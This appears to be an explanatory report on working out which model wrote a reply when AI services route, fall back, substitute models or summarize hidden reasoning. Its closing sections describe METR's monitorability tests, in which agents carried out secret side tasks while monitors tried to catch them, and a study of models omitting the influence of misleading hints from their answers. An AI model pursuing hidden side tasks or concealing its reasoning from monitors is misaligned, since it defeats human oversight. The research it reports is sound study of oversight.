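# Identifying which model produced each response when an AI service uses several models

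## What is meant by "the model" when an assistant answers?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a service that runs on large language models. A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible token (roughly a word or part of a word) is to come next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. It computes the probabilities using numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on very large amounts of text. A checkpoint is one fixed set of trained weights.

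In everyday speech, "the model" means the name at the top of the screen, which rarely identifies a single checkpoint. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model, a component that chose between them, and smaller versions of both models for users who had used up their allowance. The models have changed since then, but one name still covers several. In late November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a subscriber who selected GPT-6 got GPT-6 Sol at the four lower thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the highest. Conversely, Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that sellers list the same weights under several names at once, such as a "latest" alias, a dated version, and a free tier.

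### The path of one message

Suppose a student asks an assistant how a certain virus enters human cells. Before the question reaches a model, the service adds a wrapper: a system prompt (standing instructions that the student never sees), any documents it has retrieved, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. The wrapper can be far longer than the question. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent the bare question "What is today's date?" to dozens of models and was billed for 12 input tokens with GPT-4o but 1,247 with xAI's Grok 4.7. Most of the extra tokens were the same stored text every time. Parikh could not read that text or tell whether it was added by xAI or by the marketplace that carried the calls. A wrapper can change a reply a good deal even when the model's weights stay the same.

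Next, a program called a safety classifier checks the request for danger. It doesn't write the answer, but its result can change which model does. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several Claude models have classifiers that can decline a request, and the service can then run the same request on another Claude model. Handing a request to a second model is called a fallback. Other services also fall back when the first model is overloaded or the user has reached a limit. A fallback is sticky if later turns of the conversation also go to the second model. The student's question is harmless, but Anthropic warns that legitimate biology requests can trigger the classifier, so this is the first point at which a model other than the chosen one may write the answer.

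A router chooses which model answers each request. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into selecting a model, optionally rewriting the request, and passing the response back. In one common design, the router converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar questions in a stored index, and chooses among the models linked to them. Some routers choose a model on every turn, while others choose once and keep that model for the whole session. Either way, the user may get a model that nobody selected by hand.

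The answering model then generates the text, but a single reply can come from two models. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply partway through, and if the reply is streaming to the screen, the fallback model continues from the text already there.

The answering model may also call tools, and a tool can be another model, often called a sub-agent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that talks with the user while it delegates harder questions to GPT-5.5 in the background and relays the results, so the user hears one voice throughout. By September, the background model could be GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026).

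Many current models also work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. The student can read only a reasoning summary of that text. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that a model other than the one the user requested produces this summary.

Finally the reply travels back, often through a relay, which is a reseller or gateway that passes requests on to models run by others. OpenRouter, the marketplace that Parikh used, is one of the largest, with more than 500 models and ten million users by the figures that Yao and colleagues quote. A relay is technically able to edit the reply, or to send the request somewhere cheaper in the first place. Substitution means serving a different model from the one named without saying so, which excludes an announced fallback even if the student reads exactly the same words.

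Quantization, a harder case, means storing the weights at lower numerical precision, for instance 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly alters its behaviour. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, count undisclosed quantization as a form of substitution. One can reasonably object that a quantized copy is still the named model. The dispute is partly about words, but money is also at stake. Parikh found that OpenRouter's providers declare different precisions, and that prices for the same open model differ up to thirtyfold.

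Users reach all of these systems through an endpoint, which is the address where they send requests for a named model, regardless of what runs behind it.

### A model as a probability distribution

Cai and colleagues write P(y | x) for the probability that a model gives the reply y to the input x. Because the model produces its reply token by token, this probability is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

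A policy is the rule that turns a conversation into these probabilities. The weights, hidden instructions and settings together determine it, so the same checkpoint with different hidden instructions or settings is a different policy. In these terms, a provider serves the model it advertises if its endpoint has the same output distribution as that model for every input customers are likely to send.

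Outsiders have trouble identifying a model because they see only one draw from its distribution of replies, and different models often give the same reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models receive the request "Name a smell", one of Parikh's probes. Model A answers "lavender" 70% of the time and "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, 20% of the time. Model B answers "lavender" 65% of the time and "petrichor" 5%. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, the reply "lavender" only moves the odds from 1:1 to 70:65 in favour of A. "Petrichor" moves them to 4:1, which still leaves a one in five chance that B wrote it. Common answers carry little information about which model replied, and users usually get common answers. Across the one-word prompts that Bruckner put to 165 models, the typical model gave its most common answer 71% of the time.

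When answers are independent, their odds multiply, so five answers that each favour A by 4:1 give combined odds of 1,024:1. In Parikh's measurements with 94 candidate models, one answer to each of five questions identified the exact model in 28.1% of trials, compared with 1.1% for a blind guess. Twenty answers raised this to 78.2%, and forty to 92.5%.

A long reply contains more tokens than a short one, but each token depends on those before it, so one long reply is not equivalent to forty independent short ones. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested models with requests for random digits and strings, and concluded that evidence builds up across separate queries and not within one long response. This result may not apply to ordinary prose, which leaves more room for habits of style than a string of digits does.

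### Four questions about an endpoint

People who ask "which model is this?" may mean any of four questions, each of which calls for a different comparison. Most of the methods rely on a fingerprint, a measured pattern in a model's outputs that helps distinguish that model from others.

| Question | What the auditor compares | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: which of many models answered? | The endpoint's replies with the fingerprints of known models | Whether the true model is among the known ones |
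| Verification: was it the named model? | The endpoint's replies with those of a reference endpoint, a trusted source of the named model | Which model it was, if the test fails |
| Change: is the endpoint still what it was? | The endpoint's replies today with its own earlier replies | Whether it ever served the named model |
| Share: what part of the requests goes elsewhere? | The endpoint's mix of replies with those of the named model and of likely substitutes | Which particular requests went elsewhere |

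These answers can differ for the same endpoint. In Parikh's audit of 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, 18 matched the named model best among 94 candidates but differed measurably from other providers' versions of it. Both results can hold because the closest match need not be exact. A detected change also doesn't necessarily mean a new model. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed the change and said it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

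For the question of share, Zhang and colleagues describe the endpoint as a mixture. If P is the named model's distribution and R the substitute's, the endpoint serves

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

where ε is the routing fraction, the share of requests that go to a model other than the one named. At ε = 0 the service is as advertised, and at ε = 1 the named model never answers. The values in between are the awkward ones, because most replies are then perfectly genuine.

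A test of whether an endpoint uses the model it names has a false-positive rate, which is how often it flags an honest endpoint, and a power, which is how often it catches a real difference. Suppose the named model gives an odd answer to some probe 5% of the time, and a cheaper model gives one 50% of the time. An auditor sends the probe 20 times and raises the alarm at four or more odd answers. An honest endpoint triggers the alarm in 1.6% of audits. If the cheaper model answers every request, the alarm goes off 99.9% of the time. If it answers only 30% of requests, the rate of odd answers is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%, and power drops to 52%. If it answers only 10%, power is 12%, and a clean result is almost no evidence that the named model answered every request. Raising the alarm at three odd answers instead would increase power in that last case to 29%, but it would also increase the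 false-positive rate to 7.5%. The auditor can improve both at once only by sending more queries or using a better probe.

### Levels and units of an answer

"It was GPT-4o" may be specific enough for some purposes but not others. A model can be identified by its developer (OpenAI), family (GPT-4o), checkpoint (the version that OpenAI dates 6 August 2024) or serving configuration, which means everything else that shapes the output, including the system prompt, the precision of the weights and the hardware.

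Identifying a model at a finer level takes more evidence. With five answers, Parikh's method named the right family in 39.9% of trials and the exact model in 28.1%. A model's brand and family can also point to different developers. For example, Writer sells Palmyra x6 under its own brand but names GLM-5.2 as the base model. Two endpoints can also serve the same checkpoint with different configurations. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash that Parikh tested, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did so on 38% of calls.

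The configuration is also the level that changes most. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names for two months and recorded the label that OpenAI attaches to each response to identify the system behind it. Across 69,600 responses, those from each name, including dated versions, carried between 37 and 223 different labels. OpenAI has not published exactly what the label covers, so 223 labels need not mean 223 ways of behaving, but the results show that a dated name does not keep the configuration fixed.

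An attribution must also specify whether it covers an endpoint's traffic, a conversation, a single turn, or part of a reply, because a finding about a larger unit may not hold for the smaller units within it. If 10% of an endpoint's requests go to another model, each reply has a 10% chance of having come from that model only if the service routes requests at random. Routers and classifiers use the request's content, so the student's question about the virus may be nearly certain to go to another model, while a request for a birthday poem almost never does. If the router keeps one model for the session, evidence from ten turns can be combined. If it chooses a model for each turn, each turn has to be attributed separately, and if the model changes partway through a reply, each part of that reply does too.

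This matters to evaluators, the people who test models for ability or safety, because when they test "the model" they assume that one policy wrote the replies. If two policies did, the score reflects a blend whose proportions depend on which test questions triggered a switch. Independent testers ran into this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they were grading. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim about a system "unbound" when nobody can later recover which configuration it was about. Such a claim may be true of the system the testers used, but a later reader cannot tell whether the same system is still answering.

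## When does a conversation pass from one model to another?

A service that runs several models behind one name needs rules for switching between them. The published rules differ in what triggers a switch, how long it lasts and how the user finds out. They also go out of date quickly. OpenAI, for example, has changed ChatGPT's rules several times since August 2025.

### Difficulty and usage limits

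GPT-5's original router decided which questions needed slow reasoning. According to OpenAI, it considered the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and any explicit instruction from the user, so typing "think hard about this" could bring in the reasoning model. OpenAI kept training the router on measured correctness and on user behavior, including when users switched models by hand and which responses they preferred. The same question could therefore go to the fast model one week and the reasoning model the next, even if neither model had changed. Developers could avoid the router by calling the reasoning model through the API, the interface programs use to send requests.

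Many users disliked the early results. OpenAI soon said it had fixed buggy routing, and it brought back the older GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025). Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose lab studies routing, told Fortune he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models. He could not confirm this, and OpenAI's description mentions only a choice of which model to use. That month OpenAI also let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. The Decoder noted that users who hovered over the Regenerate button could now see which model had written an answer.

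On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped sending harder questions from free and Go users to a reasoning model and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Wired spotted the change in the release notes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Some routing by difficulty continued with GPT-5.5 in 2026, when OpenAI let users turn automatic switching between Instant and Thinking on or off. According to OpenAI, administrators of company workspaces could make the router send reasoning requests to the smaller Thinking mini, but employees could still select Thinking manually if the workspace offered it. On current Plus and Pro plans, Instant no longer moves up to a higher thinking level for complex requests, and OpenAI warns that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" won't change the level either.

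A usage limit can trigger a switch regardless of the question's topic. Under the GPT-5.5 rules, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours, after which their chats moved to a mini version until the limit reset. Someone who sent 200 test questions within three hours would have got the last 40 answers from the mini version. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped a similar rule for voice conversations, so Plus and Pro subscribers no longer move to a smaller voice model when they reach their limit (OpenAI, 2026).

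### Sensitive topics in ChatGPT

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that can switch models based on the topic of a message. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that when a conversation touches on sensitive and emotional topics, the system may switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to handle them with extra care (quoted in Willison, 2025). The router decides message by message, and the switch is temporary. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

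The Decoder noted that OpenAI had earlier described this routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower trigger than the one Turley described. Users had also found a model variant labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported complaints from paying users that they could neither turn the routing off nor easily tell when it happened. Their complaint was reasonable, since someone who had chosen GPT-4o for personal conversations was likely to have those same messages sent to another model.

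When a service chooses a model for each message, each model reads what the other wrote earlier in the conversation and may pick up its tone, which makes the turns harder to tell apart. A user who didn't ask which model was responding had little evidence of it, and an assistant's answer about its own identity may not be reliable.

ChatGPT no longer routes conversations by difficulty on the Plus and Pro plans, but OpenAI says it can still switch models automatically for safety.

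### Safety fallback in Claude

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was open only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that hand some Fable requests to a model from the weaker Opus line. Anthropic argued in its launch announcement that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable.

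At launch all these requests went to Opus 4.8. The destination now depends on the topic and on the model that the user chose, as set out in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*:

| Model chosen | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier model development | Extracting the model's reasoning |
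|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked outright |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked outright |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. A student who asks Fable 5 to tidy up a folder of lecture notes could end up with Opus because one of the files covers virology. Anthropic is also refining the Opus safeguards to consider how much it trusts an account, so two people who send identical text may get different models.

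In the Claude apps, a notice announces the switch and a label on the reply names the model that answered. The model picker then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If they do, the original request may trigger the classifier again because it is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

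Programs that call Claude through the API get a refusal instead of a fallback answer unless developers opt in to fallback. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that every request must carry the setting. A "regenerate" button often builds its own request and can leave the setting out, so the same application might return an Opus answer on the first attempt and a refusal on the second. Once a turn has fallen back, the API can send later turns straight to Opus. Those turns lack the marker that shows a switch, but the usage record still lists the model that served them.

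When an application runs several agents in one session, only the agent that triggered the classifier moves to Opus, and the others stay on Fable. The final report of a coding session may therefore combine work by both models, even if the agent that wrote the report never switched.

If a classifier stops Fable partway through a reply and Opus continues it, the reply has two authors. Suppose Fable, with policy F, wrote the first k tokens of a reply and Opus, with policy O, wrote the rest. Leaving aside how the classifier chose the stopping point, the probability of the whole reply y to the conversation x is

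P(y | x) = F(y₁ … yₖ | x) × O(yₖ₊₁ … yₙ | x, y₁ … yₖ)

Neither model alone would give the reply this probability. The second factor also depends on Fable's opening, so Opus may finish an argument it would rarely have started. The main model field in the API's response names only the model that finished the reply.

### How often Claude falls back

At launch, Anthropic said fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. In July 2026, Kilo, which sells a coding agent, counted steps rather than sessions and found that Opus had served 861 of 5,408, or 16%. Kilo's coding tasks were not a sample of ordinary use, and the company has a commercial interest in how developers choose between models.

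The difference in units cannot by itself explain the gap between 5% of sessions and 16% of steps. If all sessions were equally long, Opus's share of steps could not exceed the share of sessions with a fallback. To reach 16%, the sessions with a fallback would have to be at least 3.6 times as long as the others. A more likely explanation is that Kilo's tasks set off the classifiers more often than the average session does.

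How often a conversation switches models depends on the kind of task, as Anthropic's own tests show. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out through a command line, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but no fallback, scored 88.0%, compared with 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone.

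If the entire 3.7-point difference between Mythos and Fable came from the trials that fell back to Opus, Fable scored about 18 points lower than Mythos on those trials on average (3.7 ÷ 0.209), more than three times the overall gap between Mythos and Opus. Mythos may be furthest ahead on the tasks that trigger a cybersecurity classifier, or Opus may do badly when it takes over unfinished work. Chance could also explain some of the drop. On another coding test, ProgramBench, Anthropic published no separate score for Fable 5 because the classifiers block the central task, which is rebuilding a program from its compiled form.

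Fallback is normal on some topics. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to fall back to another model for most biology and chemistry requests at launch, and Anthropic still tells people who do routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates.

### A changed policy under an unchanged name

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that changed its behaviour without changing the model's name. The safeguard targeted requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building training systems or designing chips for them. According to the original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted, Fable would not fall back to another model in these cases. Anthropic would instead make Fable less effective through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and the user would not see the intervention.

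Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal state while it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains only a small set of weights. All three change the policy, but only fine-tuning changes the checkpoint. With the other two, the label "Claude Fable 5" would have been correct about the weights but misleading about what the user was getting. A researcher who received a poor answer could not have told whether Fable had been weakened or had made a mistake.

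Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Even an auditor who could sample randomly from all of Fable's traffic would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. Sending requests about training large models would have triggered the safeguard much sooner, but the auditor would still have needed an unmodified Fable for comparison.

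Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which left little time for anyone to try this. The system card's changelog for 11 June records the replacement, a classifier that triggers an ordinary fallback to Opus. Anthropic removed the original description but kept a short account in the chapter on model welfare, which calls the first version a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, so a crude version of such an intervention can have visible effects. Anthropic reports that the version it launched did not increase signs of distress in the model, but that doesn't measure how noticeable the intervention was to users.

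### Retired names

A conversation can also change models while nobody is using it. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Existing conversations continued on newer models, as Libero's *OpenAI elimina i vecchi modelli per puntare tutto su GPT-5.2* reported. A user who returned to an old chat could read replies from GPT-4o above a new one from GPT-5.2. OpenAI also switched custom GPTs, assistants that users had set up with their own instructions, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. The change did not affect programs that called GPT-4o through the API at that point.

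The Chinese developer DeepSeek made a similar change for programs in September 2026, when it redirected requests for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash. Such a redirect applies whatever a request contains. If a tester ran the same questions under the name V4 Pro in August and again in October, the scores would come from different models. The change isn't substitution because DeepSeek announced it, but the same redirect would be if a relay made it without telling users.

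An update may also replace only some of the models behind a name. Under "Latest" in ChatGPT's menu, Instant and Thinking now use GPT-6.2, while OpenAI says Pro still uses GPT-6 Pro.

### How commercial routers assign requests

Companies describe what their routers are supposed to respond to, but the routers' choices can look quite different. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers, including those of OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, in 14 settings. They sent each router 800 questions from 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in areas such as coding, mathematics and office work, and recorded which model it chose. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of 26 models that got it wrong.

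Wang and colleagues measured whether routers send harder questions to stronger models, using a statistic called gamma. To calculate it, they counted the pairs of questions in which the harder one went to the stronger model, subtracted the pairs in which it went to the weaker model, and divided by the total of both. Gamma is +1 if the harder question always goes to the stronger model and 0 if there is no tendency either way. No router scored above +0.20, and one of OpenRouter's settings scored −0.16, so it tended to send harder questions to weaker models.

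The benchmark a question came from was a much better guide to which model would answer it. Most of the routers sent nearly all the questions from a given benchmark to one model, largely regardless of difficulty. On a scale where 0 means no more connection than chance and 1 means the benchmark fully determines the model, most settings scored between 0.36 and 0.68. The vLLM Semantic Router reached 0.79, although the researchers had fitted it to their own training questions. Orca was the exception, at about zero, because it spread each benchmark over dozens of models. A tester who runs a single benchmark through one of the other routers may in effect be testing a single model, and the next benchmark may test a different one.

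Sending the hardest questions to the best model is often a waste of money. Wang and colleagues use a standard formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − θ)). On a question with d = 1, a strong model with θ = 2 succeeds 73% of the time and a weak one with θ = 0 succeeds 27% of the time, so choosing the strong model gains 46 percentage points. At d = 5, both nearly always fail and the gain is only 4 points. In their data, giving the expensive model the second-hardest fifth of the questions raised accuracy by 6.3 points more than giving it the hardest fifth.

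In five of the 14 settings, routers tended to send questions with longer expected answers to cheaper models, even though such questions tend to be harder. Long answers cost more from an expensive model, but a random choice between two well-chosen models, at the same average cost, significantly beat every commercial router except vLLM's. That makes the pattern hard to defend as a way to save money without losing accuracy.

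*The Routing Plateau* (2026), a study of routers that learn from examples, similarly reports that these routers chose the model with the best overall record far more often than the others, even on hard questions where the correct answers were spread more evenly across models. On average, the chosen model answered incorrectly 5.3 to 12.1 times as often on hard questions as on easy ones. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since a hard question in this study is one that few of the models can answer.

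Benchmarks are easier to tell apart than real conversations, so these results may exaggerate how neatly routers sort everyday requests. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Chen (2026) studied routers using real requests from two public collections of chat logs. Chen set one of them, RouteLLM, an open program that chooses between a strong and a weak model, to send half of the requests to the strong model. Requests involving harassment or self-harm reached the strong model 19 percentage points less often than other requests of the same length, while sexual requests reached it 10 points more often.

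The gap for medical requests was 31 points in favour of the weak model, but this number is less certain because the labels that identified these requests had failed Chen's own validity check. A second router, from Not Diamond, sent requests in all of these categories to its strong model less often than comparable requests, although its gap for self-harm was indistinguishable from zero on prompts not used in earlier analysis. The effect of topic on model choice therefore has to be measured for each router.

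## Who writes the reasoning that a user sees?

Even when one model answers every message in a conversation, a second model may write the reasoning summary that the user reads. Assistants often show this summary under a label such as "Thinking", and users can easily mistake it for the hidden reasoning itself, known as the chain of thought. Developers differ in how much they disclose about which model writes the summary.

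### How Claude's reasoning reaches the screen

Suppose the student asks Claude a hard question through an application built on Anthropic's API. Claude first writes its chain of thought. A different model summarizes it, and the summary can appear on the screen piece by piece while Claude is still working. Claude then answers from its original reasoning. It never receives the summary, according to Anthropic, and no setting returns the raw reasoning. On recent models such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, the application gets the summary only if it requests it.

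The response also contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. The application cannot read this part, but it can send it back with the student's next message. Anthropic's server then decrypts it and gives Claude the original reasoning. Claude therefore has the full reasoning from earlier in the conversation, while the student has only the summary.

A fallback can remove the reasoning from Claude's record too. No Opus model can read Fable 5.1's reasoning, so when Opus takes over a conversation from Fable 5.1, it gets only the visible messages. A switch from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 keeps the reasoning, at least on Anthropic's own API.

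Anthropic used to show users more of its models' reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned all of it. In May 2025, the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 said that a smaller model summarized only the longer thought processes, about 5% of them, and that users saw the rest in full. The forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* quotes this passage, and one participant notes that it is gone from the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. By October 2025, Anthropic's API documentation said that Claude 4 models return a summary and made no exception for short reasoning. It referred the few developers who needed the full text to the sales team.

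It is unclear when the practice changed, or whether the two documents described the same thing. A Claude transcript from 2025 may therefore contain raw reasoning, a summary, or both. A researcher who compares it with a transcript from late 2026 could mistake the summarizer's style for a change in how Claude reasons.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning through its API either, and it returns a summary only on request. Its guide mentions "summarizers" with different levels of detail. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that in the API and ChatGPT, "a summarizer model reviews and blocks harmful content", so a summary may leave things out on purpose. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model the summarizer is.

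A summary can read as if the answering model wrote it, even when a separate summarizer did. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks for the capital of France, and the summary includes "I want to keep it brief and to the point". The "I" refers to the answering model, but the summarizer may have chosen the words.

Google doesn't say which model writes the summaries of Gemini's reasoning. *Gemini thinking* describes them as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts. A passage about pricing says that thinking models generate full thoughts "and then output summaries", which, taken literally, would mean that Gemini summarizes itself. But the passage is meant to explain pricing, so it isn't enough to settle the question.

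Both companies also return the reasoning in encrypted form. OpenAI discards it if the conversation moves to another model family or to a less capable model. Google tells developers to keep sending it when they switch models, and its servers determine what is compatible.

Sometimes there is no summary. Google says the field may be empty for simple requests and some image content. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of OpenAI models on European Court of Human Rights cases, used three prompt settings and got empty summaries in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases. The models still used between 1,700 and 3,500 billed tokens for hidden reasoning, depending on the setting. In an older thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone who appears to be OpenAI staff called missing summaries "known and expected" under certain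 conditions. An empty field is therefore poor evidence that a model answered without reasoning. The bill is better evidence, since all three companies charge for the full reasoning.

### Why developers summarize

OpenAI's main stated reason is safety. A raw chain of thought may contain harmful material that the final answer leaves out, or reveal instructions that an application's developer wanted to keep private. Anthropic says only that summaries prevent misuse.

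AI companies also have a commercial reason to withhold raw reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) points out that rivals could use it to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI describes its rules for discarding encrypted reasoning as one of its safeguards against distillation.

Summaries can also be easier to read. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), participants rated several versions of a model's reasoning. The raw text came from DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and see everything it writes. Participants found this text the hardest to interpret and the most demanding to follow, and gave summaries of it middling ratings.

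These are reasonable grounds for withholding raw reasoning from the public, but they are weaker when the reader is a vetted evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential. Davies and Bearman report that several developers gave raw chains of thought to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access. Davies and Bearman want such access to become standard for qualified outsiders, but for now most people who study these models have only the summaries.

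### Progress updates between tool calls

An agent that uses tools often shows a short note before its next step, such as that it has found a bug in the login code and is about to fix it. On several recent Claude models, the answering model writes this note for the person watching, but the screen shows a summary of it, usually a sentence or two long. When the application sends the encrypted block back, Claude gets its full note again. If the application also displays reasoning summaries, nothing marks which text is a note and which is reasoning.

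Some of these notes are not written by a model. If a response hits its length limit soon after a tool call, the note may be a fixed sentence stating that this part of the response was interrupted.

OpenAI's reasoning models can produce visible text before and between stretches of hidden reasoning. OpenAI calls this text "commentary" and treats it as part of the assistant's messages, so the answering model appears to write it directly. Commentary is therefore better evidence of which OpenAI model is at work than the reasoning summary is.

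### Reading a summary as evidence about the model

The displayed text depends on two models. Let M(r | x) be the probability that the answering model writes the reasoning r in response to the conversation x, and let S(s | r) be the probability that the summarizer turns r into the summary s. The probability that the user sees s is then a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it:

P(s | x) = Σ S(s | r) × M(r | x)

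An auditor who monitors the style of the displayed reasoning will get a false alarm if the developer replaces the summarizer but keeps the same answering model. If the developer instead replaces the answering model and keeps the summarizer, much of the style may stay the same and the auditor may miss the change. A fingerprint based on word choice or formatting in the summary may identify only the summarizer.

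A shared summarizer also makes answering models harder to tell apart. If one model reasons in clipped notes and another in full sentences, the difference in style disappears when the same summarizer turns both into tidy paragraphs. By the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, two models' summaries can never be easier to tell apart than the reasoning they came from, provided that the summarizer treats both models alike and gets no other clue about which one it is reading. Some evidence survives, such as the order in which a model tries different approaches, or an unusual mistake. The number of billed reasoning tokens also depends on the answering model, not on the summary.

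Mismatches between a summary and an answer are harder to interpret. Suppose that, according to the summary, a misleading hint in the question influenced the model, but the answer doesn't mention the hint. The summarizer may have invented the influence, or the answering model may have left it out of the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models, whose raw reasoning is visible, and found such omissions even with no summarizer involved. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint's influence, the answer did not.

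The opposite mismatch, where the hint appeared in the answer but not in the reasoning, occurred in only 0.5% of cases. If commercial models behave similarly, a consideration that appears in the answer but not in the summary was probably in the raw reasoning, and the summarizer dropped it. Evaluators should therefore hesitate to cite such a gap as proof that the answering model concealed its reasons.

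Asking the model is unlikely to settle this. Suppose the summary says "I'm not sure about the second study", and the student asks Claude why it was unsure. Claude was never given that sentence. It may still have its original reasoning, but that could put the point differently or not contain it at all. With Haiku 4.5 and some other older models, Anthropic's API removes earlier reasoning once the user sends a new message, so the model has only the visible conversation. Opus also has only the visible conversation after it takes over from Fable 5.1. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 also work without the reasoning from earlier turns.

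In all these cases the model may truthfully deny having written the sentence, and an evaluator who records the denial as a lie is mistaken. The model might also offer a fluent explanation of a doubt it never had. If the student pastes the summary into the chat, Claude can then read it, but as part of the student's message.

### What summaries leave out

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summarizer may remove the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to judge how confident a model was. They say it may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add unsupported claims. This is plausible, but their experiments used raw reasoning, not summaries.

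Direct evidence on commercial summaries is scarce. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared summaries with the hidden reasoning for 18 mathematics problems answered by Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 answered by GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that some summaries dropped or distorted content. Those 33 pairs are too few to estimate reliably how often serious distortions occur. On programming problems, the paper found that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. Even the hidden reasoning may be misleading. Davies and Bearman cite evidence that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation behind its answer.

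No public experiment appears to have given a monitor, a model that checks another model's work for misconduct, both the raw reasoning and the commercial summary of the same runs. The closest is METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). METR gave AI agents an ordinary main task, such as finding a vote count on Wikipedia, and a secret side task, such as copying a certain phrase into a file. It used six main tasks and nine side tasks. METR told the monitor only about the main task and had it rate how suspicious each run looked, with the alarm set to go off on 5% of innocent runs.

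When the agent was GPT-5, monitors that saw only its actions and visible output caught 52% of the successful side tasks, while monitors that also saw its raw reasoning caught 80%. Reasoning helped much less when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which METR had only summaries. The summaries may have left out the incriminating parts, but METR also notes that monitors caught Claude very often without any reasoning, which left little room for improvement. The two agents' results also come from different selections of runs, so this comparison cannot establish how much less monitors catch when they see summaries instead of raw reasoning.

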